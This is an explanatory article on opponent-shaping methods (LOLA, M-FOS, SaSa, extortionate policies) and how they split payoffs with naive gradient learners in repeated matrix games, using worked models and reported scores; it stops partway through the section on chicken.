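# Lopsided outcomes when opponent-shaping agents face naive gradient learners

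## The games, the naive learner and what counts as a lopsided outcome

Opponent shaping is a family of techniques in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. A shaper chooses its behaviour partly to influence what another agent learns. In most experiments the other agent is a naive learner, which improves its own expected reward in small steps and treats everyone else as a fixed part of the environment. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced LOLA, the method that started the field, and found that it outscored a naive learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Later shapers won by larger margins. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, reported a near-total win for the shaper when both players were small language models.

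When a shaper outscores a naive learner, the learner sometimes still scores higher than it would have against another naive learner, and sometimes scores much lower. The gap between the shaper's and learner's scores is not enough to distinguish these cases.

### Four games

Nearly all of the evidence comes from four two-player games. In three of them, both players choose at the same time between two moves, A and B. Each cell below gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's.

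| Game | A, A | A, B | B, A | B, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma (A = cooperate, B = defect) | −1, −1 | −3, 0 | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |
| Matching pennies (A = heads, B = tails) | +1, −1 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| Chicken (A = swerve, B = go straight) | 0, 0 | −1, +1 | +1, −1 | −100, −100 |

The Cooperative AI Foundation's explanatory article *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma as years in prison. Whatever the other player does, defecting saves a year. In a single round, mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Both players would still prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each of them −1. All the payoffs can be worked out by starting both players at −2. Each player who cooperates then loses 1 and gives the other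 player 2.

Matching pennies is a zero-sum game in which one player wins when the coins match and the other wins when they differ. In its only equilibrium, both players choose heads half the time, and each has an average payoff of 0. If a player's choices are predictable, the opponent can exploit them to win more often.

Chicken has two equilibria in which one player swerves and the other goes straight, and each player prefers the one where the other swerves. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each goes straight 1% of the time. The crash payoff of −100 comes from *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the method M-FOS. Garcia Segura and colleagues used a milder version, in which each player gets 2 if both swerve and −5 if they crash. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 3.

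The Coin Game moves the dilemma onto a small grid, three squares by three in the version that Lu and colleagues used. A red player and a blue player collect coins, which appear one at a time with random position and colour. Any coin gives +1 to whoever picks it up, but if it has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2, so taking it is a kind of defection. If both players take every coin they can, their expected score is 0, because half the coins take 2 points from the other player. If each leaves the other's colour alone, they share 1 point per coin. Cooperating takes several steps of walking, and the policies are neural networks, so nobody can write down the score of a pair of policies as a formula.

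### Repeated play and policies of five numbers

Shaping needs repeated play, because a player gains nothing from what an opponent learns if the two never meet again. The experiments on the simple games repeat the same round many times, and many of them discount later rounds by a factor γ, multiplying a payoff t rounds ahead by γᵗ. Foerster and colleagues set γ to 0.96 for the prisoner's dilemma. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) mentions that discounting is equivalent to playing a game that may stop at random after any round. With γ at 0.96, the game has a 4% chance of stopping after each round and lasts 25 rounds on average.

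Repeating the game lets a player reward and punish the other's earlier moves. Under tit-for-tat, a player cooperates first and then copies the other's last move. Two tit-for-tat players earn −1 each per round, while two players who always defect earn −2 each. In both pairs, neither player can gain by switching strategy, so both are Nash equilibria of the repeated game. The folk theorems of game theory establish that there are infinitely many more. How well the learners do therefore depends on which equilibrium they reach, and as Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, converging to an equilibrium doesn't guarantee a good result.

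Most of this work uses very small policies. A memory-one policy looks only at the previous round, and five probabilities describe it completely: the chance of cooperating in the opening round and after each of the four joint outcomes. *Reactive learning strategies for iterated games* (2019) writes them as (p₀, p_CC, p_CD, p_DC, p_DD), with the player's own last move first in each pair. Tit-for-tat is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0), and always defecting is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

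Considering only memory-one policies is less restrictive than it looks. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that any score a player with a longer memory can get against a fixed memory-one policy can also be achieved by some memory-one policy. The result does not cover an opponent who learns between games, and a shaper facing one can profit from remembering earlier games. The five-number format is still in use. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) drew five-number policies at random to give their learning agents a varied pool of opponents.

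Two such policies, p and q, determine the odds of everything that follows. Suppose player 1 cooperated in the last round and player 2 defected. Player 1 now cooperates with probability p_CD and player 2 with probability q_DC, so mutual cooperation follows with probability p_CD × q_DC. Working this out for every case gives a 4 × 4 matrix M of the chances of passing from one joint outcome to the next. Let s hold the chances of the four outcomes in the opening round, and let r₁ = (−1, −3, 0, −2) hold player 1's payoffs. The value of the pair to player 1 is then

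V₁ = s (I + γM + γ²M² + …) r₁ = s (I − γM)⁻¹ r₁

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by 1 − γ turns this total into an average per round, which is how most papers report scores. Take tit-for-tat against a player who always defects. The tit-for-tat player gets −3 once and −2 from then on, which averages 0.04 × (−3) + 0.96 × (−2) = −2.04. The defector gets 0 once and −2 from then on, or −1.92.

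### The naive learner and its slide to −2

Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the adjustable numbers behind the two policies. In the small games these are just the five probabilities, passed through a function that keeps them between 0 and 1. The naive learner's update, as Foerster and colleagues give it, is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₁

where δ is the step size. The learner works out which small change in its own policy would raise its score against the other player's present policy, takes a step that way, and repeats the calculation once the other player has changed too. So it does adapt. What the formula lacks is any term for how a change in θ₁ will alter the next change in θ₂. In the matrix games a program can compute the derivative exactly. In the Coin Game and with language models it estimates the derivative from batches of play, often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm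 that limits how far one update can move a policy.

Two of these learners, starting from random policies in the prisoner's dilemma, nearly always teach themselves to defect. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, give a clean account of why. They simplify further, to policies with one chance of cooperating after the other's cooperation and another after the other's defection. Call the difference between these two chances the player's reciprocity gap. If player 1 raises its long-run rate of cooperation a little, player 2's rate rises by the same amount multiplied by player 2's reciprocity gap. When cooperating costs c and gives the other player b, the change therefore pays only if

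b × (player 2's reciprocity gap) − c > 0

that is, only if the gap exceeds c/b. With c = 1 and b = 2 the threshold is 1/2. (A discount of 0.96 pushes it up to about 0.52, since the reply comes a round late.)

Few random policies are that reciprocal. If the two chances are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the gap exceeds 1/2 only one time in eight. Most learners therefore start against an opponent who makes cooperation a loss, and the gradient lowers both of the learner's chances of cooperating. The opponent's chances are usually falling too. Once they are all near zero, so are both reciprocity gaps, which means cooperation earns almost nothing back and every further step moves towards defection. A player who kept a large gap could have made cooperation worthwhile for the other, but the naive update does not account for that benefit.

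Experiments spanning nearly a decade have found that naive learners tend to defect against each other. Foerster and colleagues ran 50 pairs with exact gradients in 2017 and got an average of −1.98 per round, and Lu and colleagues reported the same figure in 2022. Garcia Segura and colleagues had language models play a dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and two naive learners scored exactly 1.00 each, the payoff for mutual defection. In the 2026 experiments of Weis and colleagues, learning agents trained only against one another also ended up in mutual defection.

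The −2 result holds for pairs of gradient learners with ordinary random starts, the setting of most shaping experiments, but not for all learners. Fujimoto and Kaneko (2019), in *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a close relative of the gradient update and found that two learners who both start near tit-for-tat reach full cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated a population of 2,500 gradient learners, which all ended up defecting when their learning rates were equal but settled on a generous form of tit-for-tat when the rates varied. Q-learning can also reach cooperation in self-play, as the title of *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* indicates.

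### What a shaper does differently

A naive learner improves its own score while treating its opponent's parameters, θ₂, as fixed. A shaper accounts for how θ₂ changes in response to its own play. In Meulemans and colleagues' formulation, the shaper maximises its total score over a trial, which is a run of many episodes. Each episode is one repeated game, and the learner updates its policy between episodes. The shaper can therefore accept a poor score early if the learner's resulting update leads to better scores for the shaper later. As long as the learner's update rule stays the same, the shaper can treat the learner as part of its environment and use ordinary reinforcement learning. The arrangement is lopsided from the start because only the shaper takes the other player's learning into account. Methods differ in how far ahead they look. LOLA anticipates a single update, while M-FOS trains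 over trials of up to 100.

### Judging the score

Three main comparisons help interpret a pair of scores. The first is between the shaper's score and the learner's, which gives the size of the gap. The second compares each score with the no-shaper baseline, which is what a naive learner gets when paired with another naive learner, and shows whether the shaper's presence helped or hurt. The third compares each score with the guaranteed payoff, the most a player can secure whatever the other does. A player can secure −2 in the prisoner's dilemma by always defecting and −1 in chicken by always swerving. The baselines in the first three rows below come from Lu and colleagues, and those in the other two come from Garcia Segura and colleagues.

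| Game | No-shaper baseline | Guaranteed payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma (0, −1, −2, −3) | −1.98 | −2 |
| Matching pennies | 0 | 0 |
| Chicken, crash −100 | 0 | −1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma (4, 3, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 1 |
| Chicken, crash −5 | 2.00 | 1 |

The Coin Game has no such simple guarantee, because a player's worst case depends on how well it can race its opponent to the coins.

Three kinds of outcome matter in the dilemma. In equal cooperation, the shaper and the learner beat the baseline by the same amount, for example by scoring −1.0 each. In unequal gain, such as −0.8 for the shaper and −1.6 for the learner, the shaper gains more, but the learner still does better than it would have with another naive learner. In extraction, such as −0.5 for the shaper and −2.2 for the learner, the shaper gains and the learner falls below the baseline.

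The two unequal invented pairs differ mainly in how often the shaper cooperates. The learner cooperates in about 93% of rounds in both, while the shaper cooperates in 67% under unequal gain and 37% under extraction. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so the learner's payoff falls below −2 exactly when the shaper cooperates less than half as often as the learner.

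The game limits which outcomes can occur. In matching pennies, whatever one side wins the other loses, so a shaper that beats the baseline of 0 has extracted payoff from the learner. In chicken, no outcome in the table gives the two players more than 0 between them, so there is no surplus to share unequally, and a shaper that scores +1 leaves the learner at −1. That learner still gets the payoff it can guarantee itself, and swerving is its best reply to a shaper that will not swerve. A learner at −2.2 in the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, could have done better by defecting throughout.

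The baseline average can also hide lopsided runs. In chicken, the baseline of 2.00 is the mean of runs that ended at 3 and 1 or at 1 and 3, although neither player was a shaper. A single run ending at 3 and 1 is therefore not evidence of shaping. The evidence is that Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaper consistently got its preferred result, averaging 2.98 to its opponent's 1.01.

Fujimoto and Kaneko found that identical learners can settle into unequal scores in the prisoner's dilemma too, but only if the payoffs for defecting against a cooperator and cooperating against a defector add up to more than the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The two sums are equal for both dilemmas in the table, which rules out this explanation for lopsided outcomes there, at least in their model. With the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the first sum is larger by 1, so an experimenter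 who used them could mistake a lopsided outcome caused by the starting policies for shaping.

The papers' terms do not match the distinction between extraction and unequal gain. Lu and colleagues write that M-FOS "exploits" naive learners when the scores are −0.51 and −2.14, which is extraction. Fujimoto and Kaneko also write of exploitation, but the weaker player in their unequal outcomes still scores more than it would under mutual defection. The term "extortion" is more confusing. In Press and Dyson's strict sense, an extortionate policy is a fixed policy that makes cooperation the other player's best reply while keeping the larger share of the gains. A learner who gives in to it ends up above −2, so extortion that works as designed produces unequal gain. Yet Weis and colleagues use "extortion of naive learners" as a general name for what the best shaper does to a naive learner, which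 also covers extraction. The Cooperative AI Foundation's article tries to separate the two senses by writing the technical one with a capital E.

The word "equilibrium" causes similar trouble. Garcia Segura and colleagues describe their shapers as guiding opponents towards "exploitable equilibria", and in the prisoner's dilemma the final scores were 3.96 for the shaper and 0.10 for the learner. The learner would have scored at least 1 by always defecting, so its policy was not a best response and the pair was not at a Nash equilibrium. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the learner never settled on a policy. It swung back and forth as the shaper changed its own policy, and the −2.14 is an average over those swings.

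## How a fixed reciprocating policy takes the larger share from a learner

A shaper can influence a learner by picking one policy and keeping it for the whole trial while the learner adapts. The naive learner assumes that the other player is a fixed part of the environment, and in this case the assumption is correct. The learner can still get the smaller share even if it finds its best reply, because the shaper chose the policy it is replying to. Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2022), in *Oracles & Followers*, study this arrangement as a Stackelberg problem, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then plays the best reply.

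### A model with two probabilities

The following model is only an illustration and comes from none of the papers. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 0, −1, −2 and −3, suppose the shaper cooperates with probability a after the learner has cooperated and with probability b after the learner has defected. Its reciprocity gap is a − b. The learner cooperates in a share q of all rounds, so in the long run the shaper cooperates in a share b + (a − b)q. Counting from −2, with each cooperation costing a player 1 and giving the other 2, their average payoffs are

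learner: −2 + 2b + (2(a − b) − 1)q

shaper: −2 − b + (2 − (a − b))q

The learner's gradient is the coefficient of q in the first line. It pushes the learner toward cooperation only if a − b exceeds 1/2, the same threshold that two naive learners usually fail to reach with each other. In the second line, the coefficient of q is always at least 1, so the shaper gains whenever the learner cooperates more.

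A more complicated policy would not help the learner. Cooperating lowers its payoff by 1 now and raises it by 2(a − b) in the next round, whatever happened earlier, so its best reply is either to always cooperate or to always defect.

The shaper gains nothing by forgiving defection. Once the learner always cooperates, the shaper scores −a and the learner scores −3 + 2a. Raising b would mean raising a as well to keep the gap above 1/2, which would lower the shaper's score, so its best choice is b = 0.

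| a | Shaper | Learner | Learner's gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | −0.8 | −1.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | −0.6 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| just above 0.5 | about −0.5 | about −2 | almost 0 |

The first row is tit-for-tat. In the third, the shaper defects in four rounds out of ten against a learner that always cooperates. The learner still cooperates because always defecting against this shaper earns −2 per round, while always cooperating earns −1.8. Cooperating lowers the learner's payoff by 1 per round, but the shaper cooperates in return in 60% of rounds, which adds 1.2. The learner also does better than the no-shaper baseline of −1.98, so the result is unequal gain. Compared with mutual defection, the two players gain 1.6 per round in total, of which the shaper gets 1.4. The learner would have gained 1 with a tit-for-tat partner, but its update doesn't take into account the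 shaper's share or what a fairer partner would offer.

The larger the share the shaper demands, the more slowly the learner moves towards cooperation. With a at 0.6, the learner's gradient is a fifth of what it is under tit-for-tat, so a learner taking small steps needs about five times as many updates to move the same distance, and the shaper scores less in the meantime. At exactly 0.5, the gradient is zero and the learner doesn't move. A shaper judged on its total score over a short trial should therefore demand a smaller share than one with thousands of updates ahead of it.

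### The ceiling at −0.5

No fixed policy can do better than the last row of the table against a learner that plays a full best reply, even if the policy has a long memory. Let x be the share of rounds in which the shaper cooperates and y the share in which the learner does. The learner can secure −2 by always defecting, so its best reply earns at least that:

−2 − y + 2x ≥ −2, and therefore x ≥ y/2

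Putting this into the shaper's payoff gives

−2 − x + 2y ≤ −2 + 3y/2 ≤ −0.5

since y cannot exceed 1. Discounting changes how much each round counts in x and y but leaves the argument as it is. The shaper can't earn more than −0.5, and it can't hold the learner below −2.

Both limits assume that the learner has finished learning and that the shaper's policy stays fixed. A learner that still cooperates half the time against a constant defector averages −2.5 until it learns to defect. M-FOS, which changes its policy between episodes, held a naive learner to −2.14. Gerstgrasser and Parkes showed the same effect starkly by giving their leader an extra input indicating whether the follower was still learning its response. The leader learned to play like tit-for-tat during that stage and then defect throughout the real game, against a follower that had committed to cooperating.

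The same reasoning covers the other matrix games. In matching pennies, the learner's best reply earns at least 0, so a fixed shaper earns at most 0. In chicken, the shaper doesn't need to reciprocate, since always going straight earns it the highest payoff in every round.

### Extortionate policies

Fixed policies of this kind became well known through Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. They showed that one player, acting alone, can force a straight-line relation between the two scores. For an extortionate policy in the dilemma above, the relation is

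shaper's score + 2 = χ × (learner's score + 2)

The shaper's surplus over mutual defection is always χ times the learner's, so the learner can raise or lower both surpluses but cannot change their ratio. Press and Dyson call χ the extortion factor. In the model with b = 0, the shaper cooperates a times as often as the learner, whatever the learner does, which gives χ = (2 − a)/(2a − 1). The factor is 1 for tit-for-tat and 7 for a = 0.6, and it grows without limit as a falls towards 0.5.

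With these payoffs, Press and Dyson's general formula for the four chances of cooperating after a first round is

(p_CC, p_CD, p_DC, p_DD) = (1 − φ(χ − 1), 1 − φ(1 + 2χ), φ(χ + 2), 0)

where φ is any positive number up to 1/(1 + 2χ). For a factor of 7, the largest φ gives (0.6, 0, 0.6, 0), which is the policy in the table. Halving φ gives (0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0). This second policy takes account of the shaper's own last move as well, yet it also cooperates in 60% of rounds with a full cooperator and produces the same scores. Every policy in the family defects after mutual defection. The shaper's best score is −(2 + χ)/(1 + 2χ), which tends to −0.5 as χ grows, so extortion runs into the same ceiling. With the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a factor of 3 gives the shaper about 3.73 and the learner 1.91, and the shaper's limit is 13/3.

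An extortioner needs a partner who gives in. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) point out in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* that two extortioners who meet end up with no surplus. Each returns only part of the other's cooperation, so the cooperation dies out.

Press and Dyson distinguish a player who merely adjusts its policy to raise its own score from one with a "theory of mind", who realises that the other player might change policy in response. The second kind of player can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both scores, in the hope that the extortioner will lower χ. The dilemma then becomes an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Refusing works only if the extortioner responds to it. If the extortioner has fixed its policy and, in Press and Dyson's phrase, "gone to lunch", the learner just loses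 its small gain by refusing. A naive learner never refuses on purpose, which is no disadvantage against a fixed policy.

People seem to behave in much the same way when they know they are facing a machine. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes laboratory games between people and computer players. When the experiment ran long enough and the subjects knew their opponent was a computer, extortion earned more than generosity, and over half of the extortioners ended up averaging more than the payoff for mutual cooperation.

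### Whether small steps lead to cooperation

The shaper benefits from the learner's best reply only if the learner reaches it. A gradient learner follows only the local slope of its payoff, so it could stop at a policy that no small change improves but a large change would. Press and Dyson tested this with ten simulated learners against a policy with an extortion factor of 5, using the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs. All ten reached full cooperation, where the extortioner gets 3.94 and the learner 1.59.

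Press and Dyson had no proof that this would always happen. Chen and Zinger later supplied one, according to *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (Mirani and McAvoy, 2021). Their proof covers extortionate policies, as well as fair and generous ones that also make the two players' scores rise together linearly. Against any of these policies, every path along which the learner's score keeps rising ends in cooperation if the sum of the payoffs for defecting against a cooperator and cooperating against a defector is more than twice the mutual-defection payoff and less than twice the mutual-cooperation payoff. Here the sum is −3, between −4 and −2, so the condition holds.

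Even a learner that starts by always defecting can raise its payoff by becoming slightly more likely to cooperate after mutual defection. With these payoffs, Press and Dyson's formula for the gradient of that change reduces to 3/(1 + 2χ). At a factor of χ = 7, the gradient is 0.2, the same as in the table.

Other fixed policies can trap a learner in defection. Mirani and McAvoy used the textbook payoffs and a policy that cooperated 99.7% of the time after mutual cooperation and less than 2% of the time after anything else. From 100,000 random starts, about 61% of the learners ended in constant defection, where the learner earned 1.06 and the fixed player 0.99. Learners that reached cooperation earned 2.57, and the fixed player earned 3.29. The policy rewards sustained cooperation, but a learner that mostly defects gets almost nothing back for an occasional cooperative move, so its gradient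 points away from cooperation. In a sample of 1,000 random memory-one policies, only a minority left learners with more than one possible stopping point. Still, to be sure of its share, a shaper has to reward the first small steps toward cooperation as well as sustained cooperation.

A fixed policy can also lead a learner to a fair outcome. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) describes "unbending" players that do this even when the adapting opponent is an extortioner.

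### Two tests with trained shapers

Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *The Good Shepherd*, trained a shaper of this fixed kind. In each trial, the shaper kept one five-number policy while a learner with a random starting policy made 50 gradient updates against it. The shaper's score was its total payoff over all 50 updates. The shaper's policy changed only between trials, and each of the 10,000 trials used a new learner. One version of the training differentiated the shaper's score through all the learner's updates. The other tried 256 slightly altered copies of the shaper's policy and moved the policy towards those that scored well, which required no access to the learner's workings.

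Balaguer and colleagues tested the trained policy on 12 symmetric two-move games, each with the payoffs 0, −1, −2 and −3 in a different arrangement. They compared it with always cooperating, always defecting, random play, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift, which repeats a move that paid well and switches after one that paid badly. The first version also had a LOLA baseline. The trained policy only matched the best alternative in 11 games, but in the prisoner's dilemma it clearly beat all of them in both versions.

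The payoffs explain this pattern. In nine of the other 11 games, a shaper that plays the same move every round can make the learner's best reply the one that gives the shaper 0, the highest payoff in the game. In the remaining two, the learner can secure −1 for itself and no outcome gives the pair more than −2 in total, so the shaper can get at most −1, which it already gets by always defecting. The prisoner's dilemma is the only one of the 12 games in which a shaper has to reciprocate to do well. It is also the only one in which a shaper could do better than the best simple alternative, since tit-for-tat gets −1 there and the upper limit is −0.5. The 11 ties therefore don't count against the method, but the evidence for it comes from a single game. Balaguer and colleagues' curves, averaged over five random seeds, show the shaper's return but not the learner's.

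Gerstgrasser and Parkes judged the final scores to be at or very near the theoretical optimum in all 12 games. But they objected that the shaper's total includes rounds played while the learner is still learning, so training may favor a policy that is quick to learn over one that would score higher in the end. They showed this in a small coordination game, where a leader rewarded during the follower's learning did not reliably find the better commitment. They also accepted that the total is a reasonable goal for anyone who cares about the learning period, as Balaguer and colleagues did. A low value of a creates the same trade-off in the model.

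A later retest was less flattering. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, ran the Good Shepherd method against PPO learners in a prisoner's dilemma with a finite number of rounds. The shaper averaged −1.0 and the learner −1.3, while two naive learners got −2.0 each. These scores imply that the shaper cooperated in about 80% of rounds and the learner in about 90%. So the shaper took the larger share, but it earned no more than two tit-for-tat players would, and the learner did far better than the baseline. One likely reason for the modest result is that a greedy policy leaves PPO learners a slope so slight that sampling noise can hide it. In matching pennies both sides scored 0.0, as the ceiling argument requires. (The method's large wins in the Coin Game depend on peculiarities of that grid.)

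M-FOS normally benefits from facing a learner that takes many updates to respond, so in the other test, from the M-FOS paper, Lu and colleagues also trained it against one that responds at once. Before each episode, this opponent saw the shaper's next policy and took a thousand steps of gradient ascent to find its best reply. M-FOS could still change its policy between episodes, but it gained nothing by doing so because the opponent had always adapted before play started, so it faced the same problem as a fixed shaper.

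M-FOS averaged −0.71 per round. The possible pairs of scores against its policy lay close to a straight line tilted in the shaper's favour, so M-FOS had learned a nearly extortionate policy without being designed to. If the line were exact and the opponent cooperated in every round, −0.71 would mean an extortion factor of about 3 and a score of −1.58 for the opponent, well above mutual defection. M-FOS had scored 0.2 better per round, at −0.51, against an ordinary naive learner, which learns more slowly and so lost the protection that a prompt best reply provides.

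## How LOLA's one-step look-ahead treats a naive learner

LOLA changes its policy alongside the learner's, choosing each change by looking one learning step ahead. A shaper with a fixed policy has to wait for the learner to find its best reply. In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA takes the larger share of the gains, but the learner still does better than it would with another naive learner. In chicken, LOLA gets nearly everything.

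### The extra term in the update

Let V₁ and θ₁ be the shaper's score and parameters, and V₂ and θ₂ the learner's. Foerster and colleagues start by predicting that the learner will take one gradient step:

Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂

Here η is the look-ahead rate, the step size that the shaper assumes. The shaper then tries to raise the score it will have after that step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). For a small step this is roughly

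V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · Δθ₂

The learner's gradient depends on how the shaper plays, so Δθ₂ depends on θ₁. Differentiating through that dependence gives the LOLA update:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

The last term is the product of two factors. The first is how much the shaper's score would change if the learner's parameters changed, and the second is how much a change in the shaper's own policy would alter the learner's gradient. If either factor is zero, the term vanishes and LOLA's update is the same as a naive learner's.

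In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the shaper has no leverage over the learner. If the shaper cooperates with probability p and the learner with probability q, the learner's score is −2 − q + 2p. The slope in q is −1 for every p, so the shaper cannot make cooperation more attractive to the learner, even though the shaper's own score depends heavily on q. In a repeated game, the shaper can do so by making its own cooperation depend on the learner's.

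To compute its update, the shaper has to know the learner's parameters and payoffs and calculate second derivatives. When the parameters are hidden, Foerster and colleagues estimate them from the learner's past moves, choosing the values that make those moves most likely.

### How the look-ahead rate sets the shares

The illustrative two-probability model shows what the extra term does in the repeated game. As before, a and b are the shaper's chances of cooperating after the learner cooperates and after it defects, and q is the learner's rate of cooperation. The LOLA update pushes a and b in these directions:

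a: −q + 2η(2 − a + b)

b: −(1 − q) − 2η(2 − a + b)

The first part of each line is the ordinary gradient, which is never positive because cooperating always lowers the shaper's payoff. The second part is the correction, which raises a and lowers b, widening the reciprocity gap. Both parts lower b, so it falls to 0.

Once the learner cooperates in every round, the push on a is −1 + 2η(2 − a). It vanishes at

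a = 2 − 1/(2η)

with a cap at 1. The learner keeps cooperating only if a exceeds 1/2, which requires a look-ahead rate above 1/3. At rates of 1/2 or more, a reaches the cap and the shaper plays tit-for-tat.

| Look-ahead rate η | a | Learner cooperates | Shaper | Learner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 60% | −1.10 | −2.00 |
| 0.35 | 0.57 | 100% | −0.57 | −1.86 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 100% | −0.75 | −1.50 |
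| 0.45 | 0.89 | 100% | −0.89 | −1.22 |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 100% | −1.00 | −1.00 |

When η is below 1/3, full cooperation breaks down. The shaper cuts a below 1/2, and the learner starts to defect. A high value of a then lowers the shaper's payoff by less, because the shaper has less cooperation to reward. With small steps, the pair settles at a = 1/2, with the learner cooperating in a fraction 3η of the rounds.

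A shaper that expects a faster learner ends up more generous because it predicts that each increase in *a* will produce a bigger move toward cooperation. This effect depends on the learning rate the shaper assumes, which Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) note in *COLA* may differ from the learner's actual rate. LOLA's look-ahead rate determines the division, and nothing in the update searches for the most profitable one, which lies just above 1/3 in the model.

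The thresholds of 1/3 and 1/2 don't carry over to the experiments because the effect of a look-ahead rate depends on the scale of the payoffs. Multiplying all the payoffs by 10 multiplies the ordinary gradient by 10 and the correction by 100. Foerster and colleagues' V is a discounted total, about 25 times the average per round, so a given rate in their experiments acts like one 25 times larger in the model.

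The experiments also store each probability as its log-odds, an unbounded number. Doing the same in the model multiplies the correction, relative to the ordinary gradient, by (q(1 − q))², where q is the learner's probability of cooperating. That factor is 1/16 when q is 0.5 and 0.008 when q is 0.9. LOLA's influence is therefore strongest early on and fades as the learner becomes cooperative.

### Scores in the prisoner's dilemma

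Foerster and colleagues paired one LOLA agent with one naive learner, using exact gradients and a step size of 0.5. The LOLA agent averaged −1.28 per round and the naive learner −1.54. In the same set of experiments, two naive learners paired with each other got −1.99 each. Four years later, Lu and colleagues repeated the pairing of LOLA with a naive learner, using 100 updates per trial and ten runs, and got −1.30 for LOLA and −1.52 for the naive learner.

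In the 2018 experiment, both agents did better than two naive learners playing each other, but LOLA gained more (0.71) than the naive learner (0.45). Judging by the scores, LOLA cooperated in about 55% of rounds and the learner in about 63%, a small difference.

The result is also weak for the shaper. LOLA earned less than the −1 that tit-for-tat gets from a cooperating learner, and far less than the fixed-policy ceiling of −0.5. It earned more with a second LOLA agent than with a naive learner. The averages don't show whether every run stopped at partial cooperation or some runs reached full cooperation while others ended in defection.

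*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) reran exact LOLA on the original payoffs and closely matched the 2018 scores for pairs of LOLA agents and pairs of naive learners. This supports the implementation, but the check didn't include a LOLA agent playing a naive learner, so the evidence on that pairing still comes from the 2018 and 2022 runs.

LOLA's lead is small partly because it accounts for so little of the learner's response. Levi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Danger Of Arrogance*, describe LOLA as a rough approximation to a Stackelberg leader's strategy. An exact leader would find the learner's best reply to each of the leader's possible policies, then choose the policy that gives the leader the best result. LOLA replaces each search with a single gradient step.

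Levi and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with random sampling in their shaper, SaSa. At each update, SaSa samples 20 altered versions of its own policy. For each one, it samples 20 altered versions of the learner's policy, assumes the learner will pick the version that is best for the learner, and scores the resulting pair of policies. SaSa then moves its own policy a tenth of the way towards the version that scored highest.

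After 5,000 steps against a naive learner, SaSa averaged −0.73 and the learner −1.98 over 100 trials. The learner was cooperating in about 86% of rounds and SaSa in about 44%. SaSa took nearly all of the gain, and the learner ended up almost at the no-shaper baseline, on the border between unequal gain and extraction. A shaper could therefore leave the naive learner much worse off than LOLA did. Levi and colleagues suggest that SaSa had learned an extortionate policy on average, which fits with the learner ending up so close to its guaranteed payoff.

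### Matching pennies

LOLA's advantage almost disappears in matching pennies. Lu and colleagues report an average of 0.02 for LOLA and −0.02 for the naive learner.

In the one-shot game, if the shaper plays heads with probability p and the learner with probability q, the shaper's score is (2p − 1)(2q − 1) and the learner's is the negative of that. The ordinary gradient pushes p towards the side that beats the learner's current bias. LOLA's correction is −8η(2p − 1), which always pulls p back towards one half, because a shaper that leans towards heads gives the learner a reason to move towards tails, and that move would lower the shaper's score.

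With small steps, the two players spiral in to even odds. The shaper profits from the learner's initial bias and gains nothing more once that bias is gone, however long the trial lasts. Lu and colleagues saw the same pattern in the repeated game, where LOLA gradually approached the equilibrium. In a tournament Foerster and colleagues ran against several older learning algorithms, LOLA had the highest average score in the prisoner's dilemma but finished near the middle in matching pennies.

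### Chicken and early commitment

In chicken the correction pushes the shaper away from the safe choice. Let p and q now be the chances that the shaper and the learner go straight. With a crash payoff of −100, their scores in the one-shot game are

V₁ = p − q − 100pq

V₂ = q − p − 100pq

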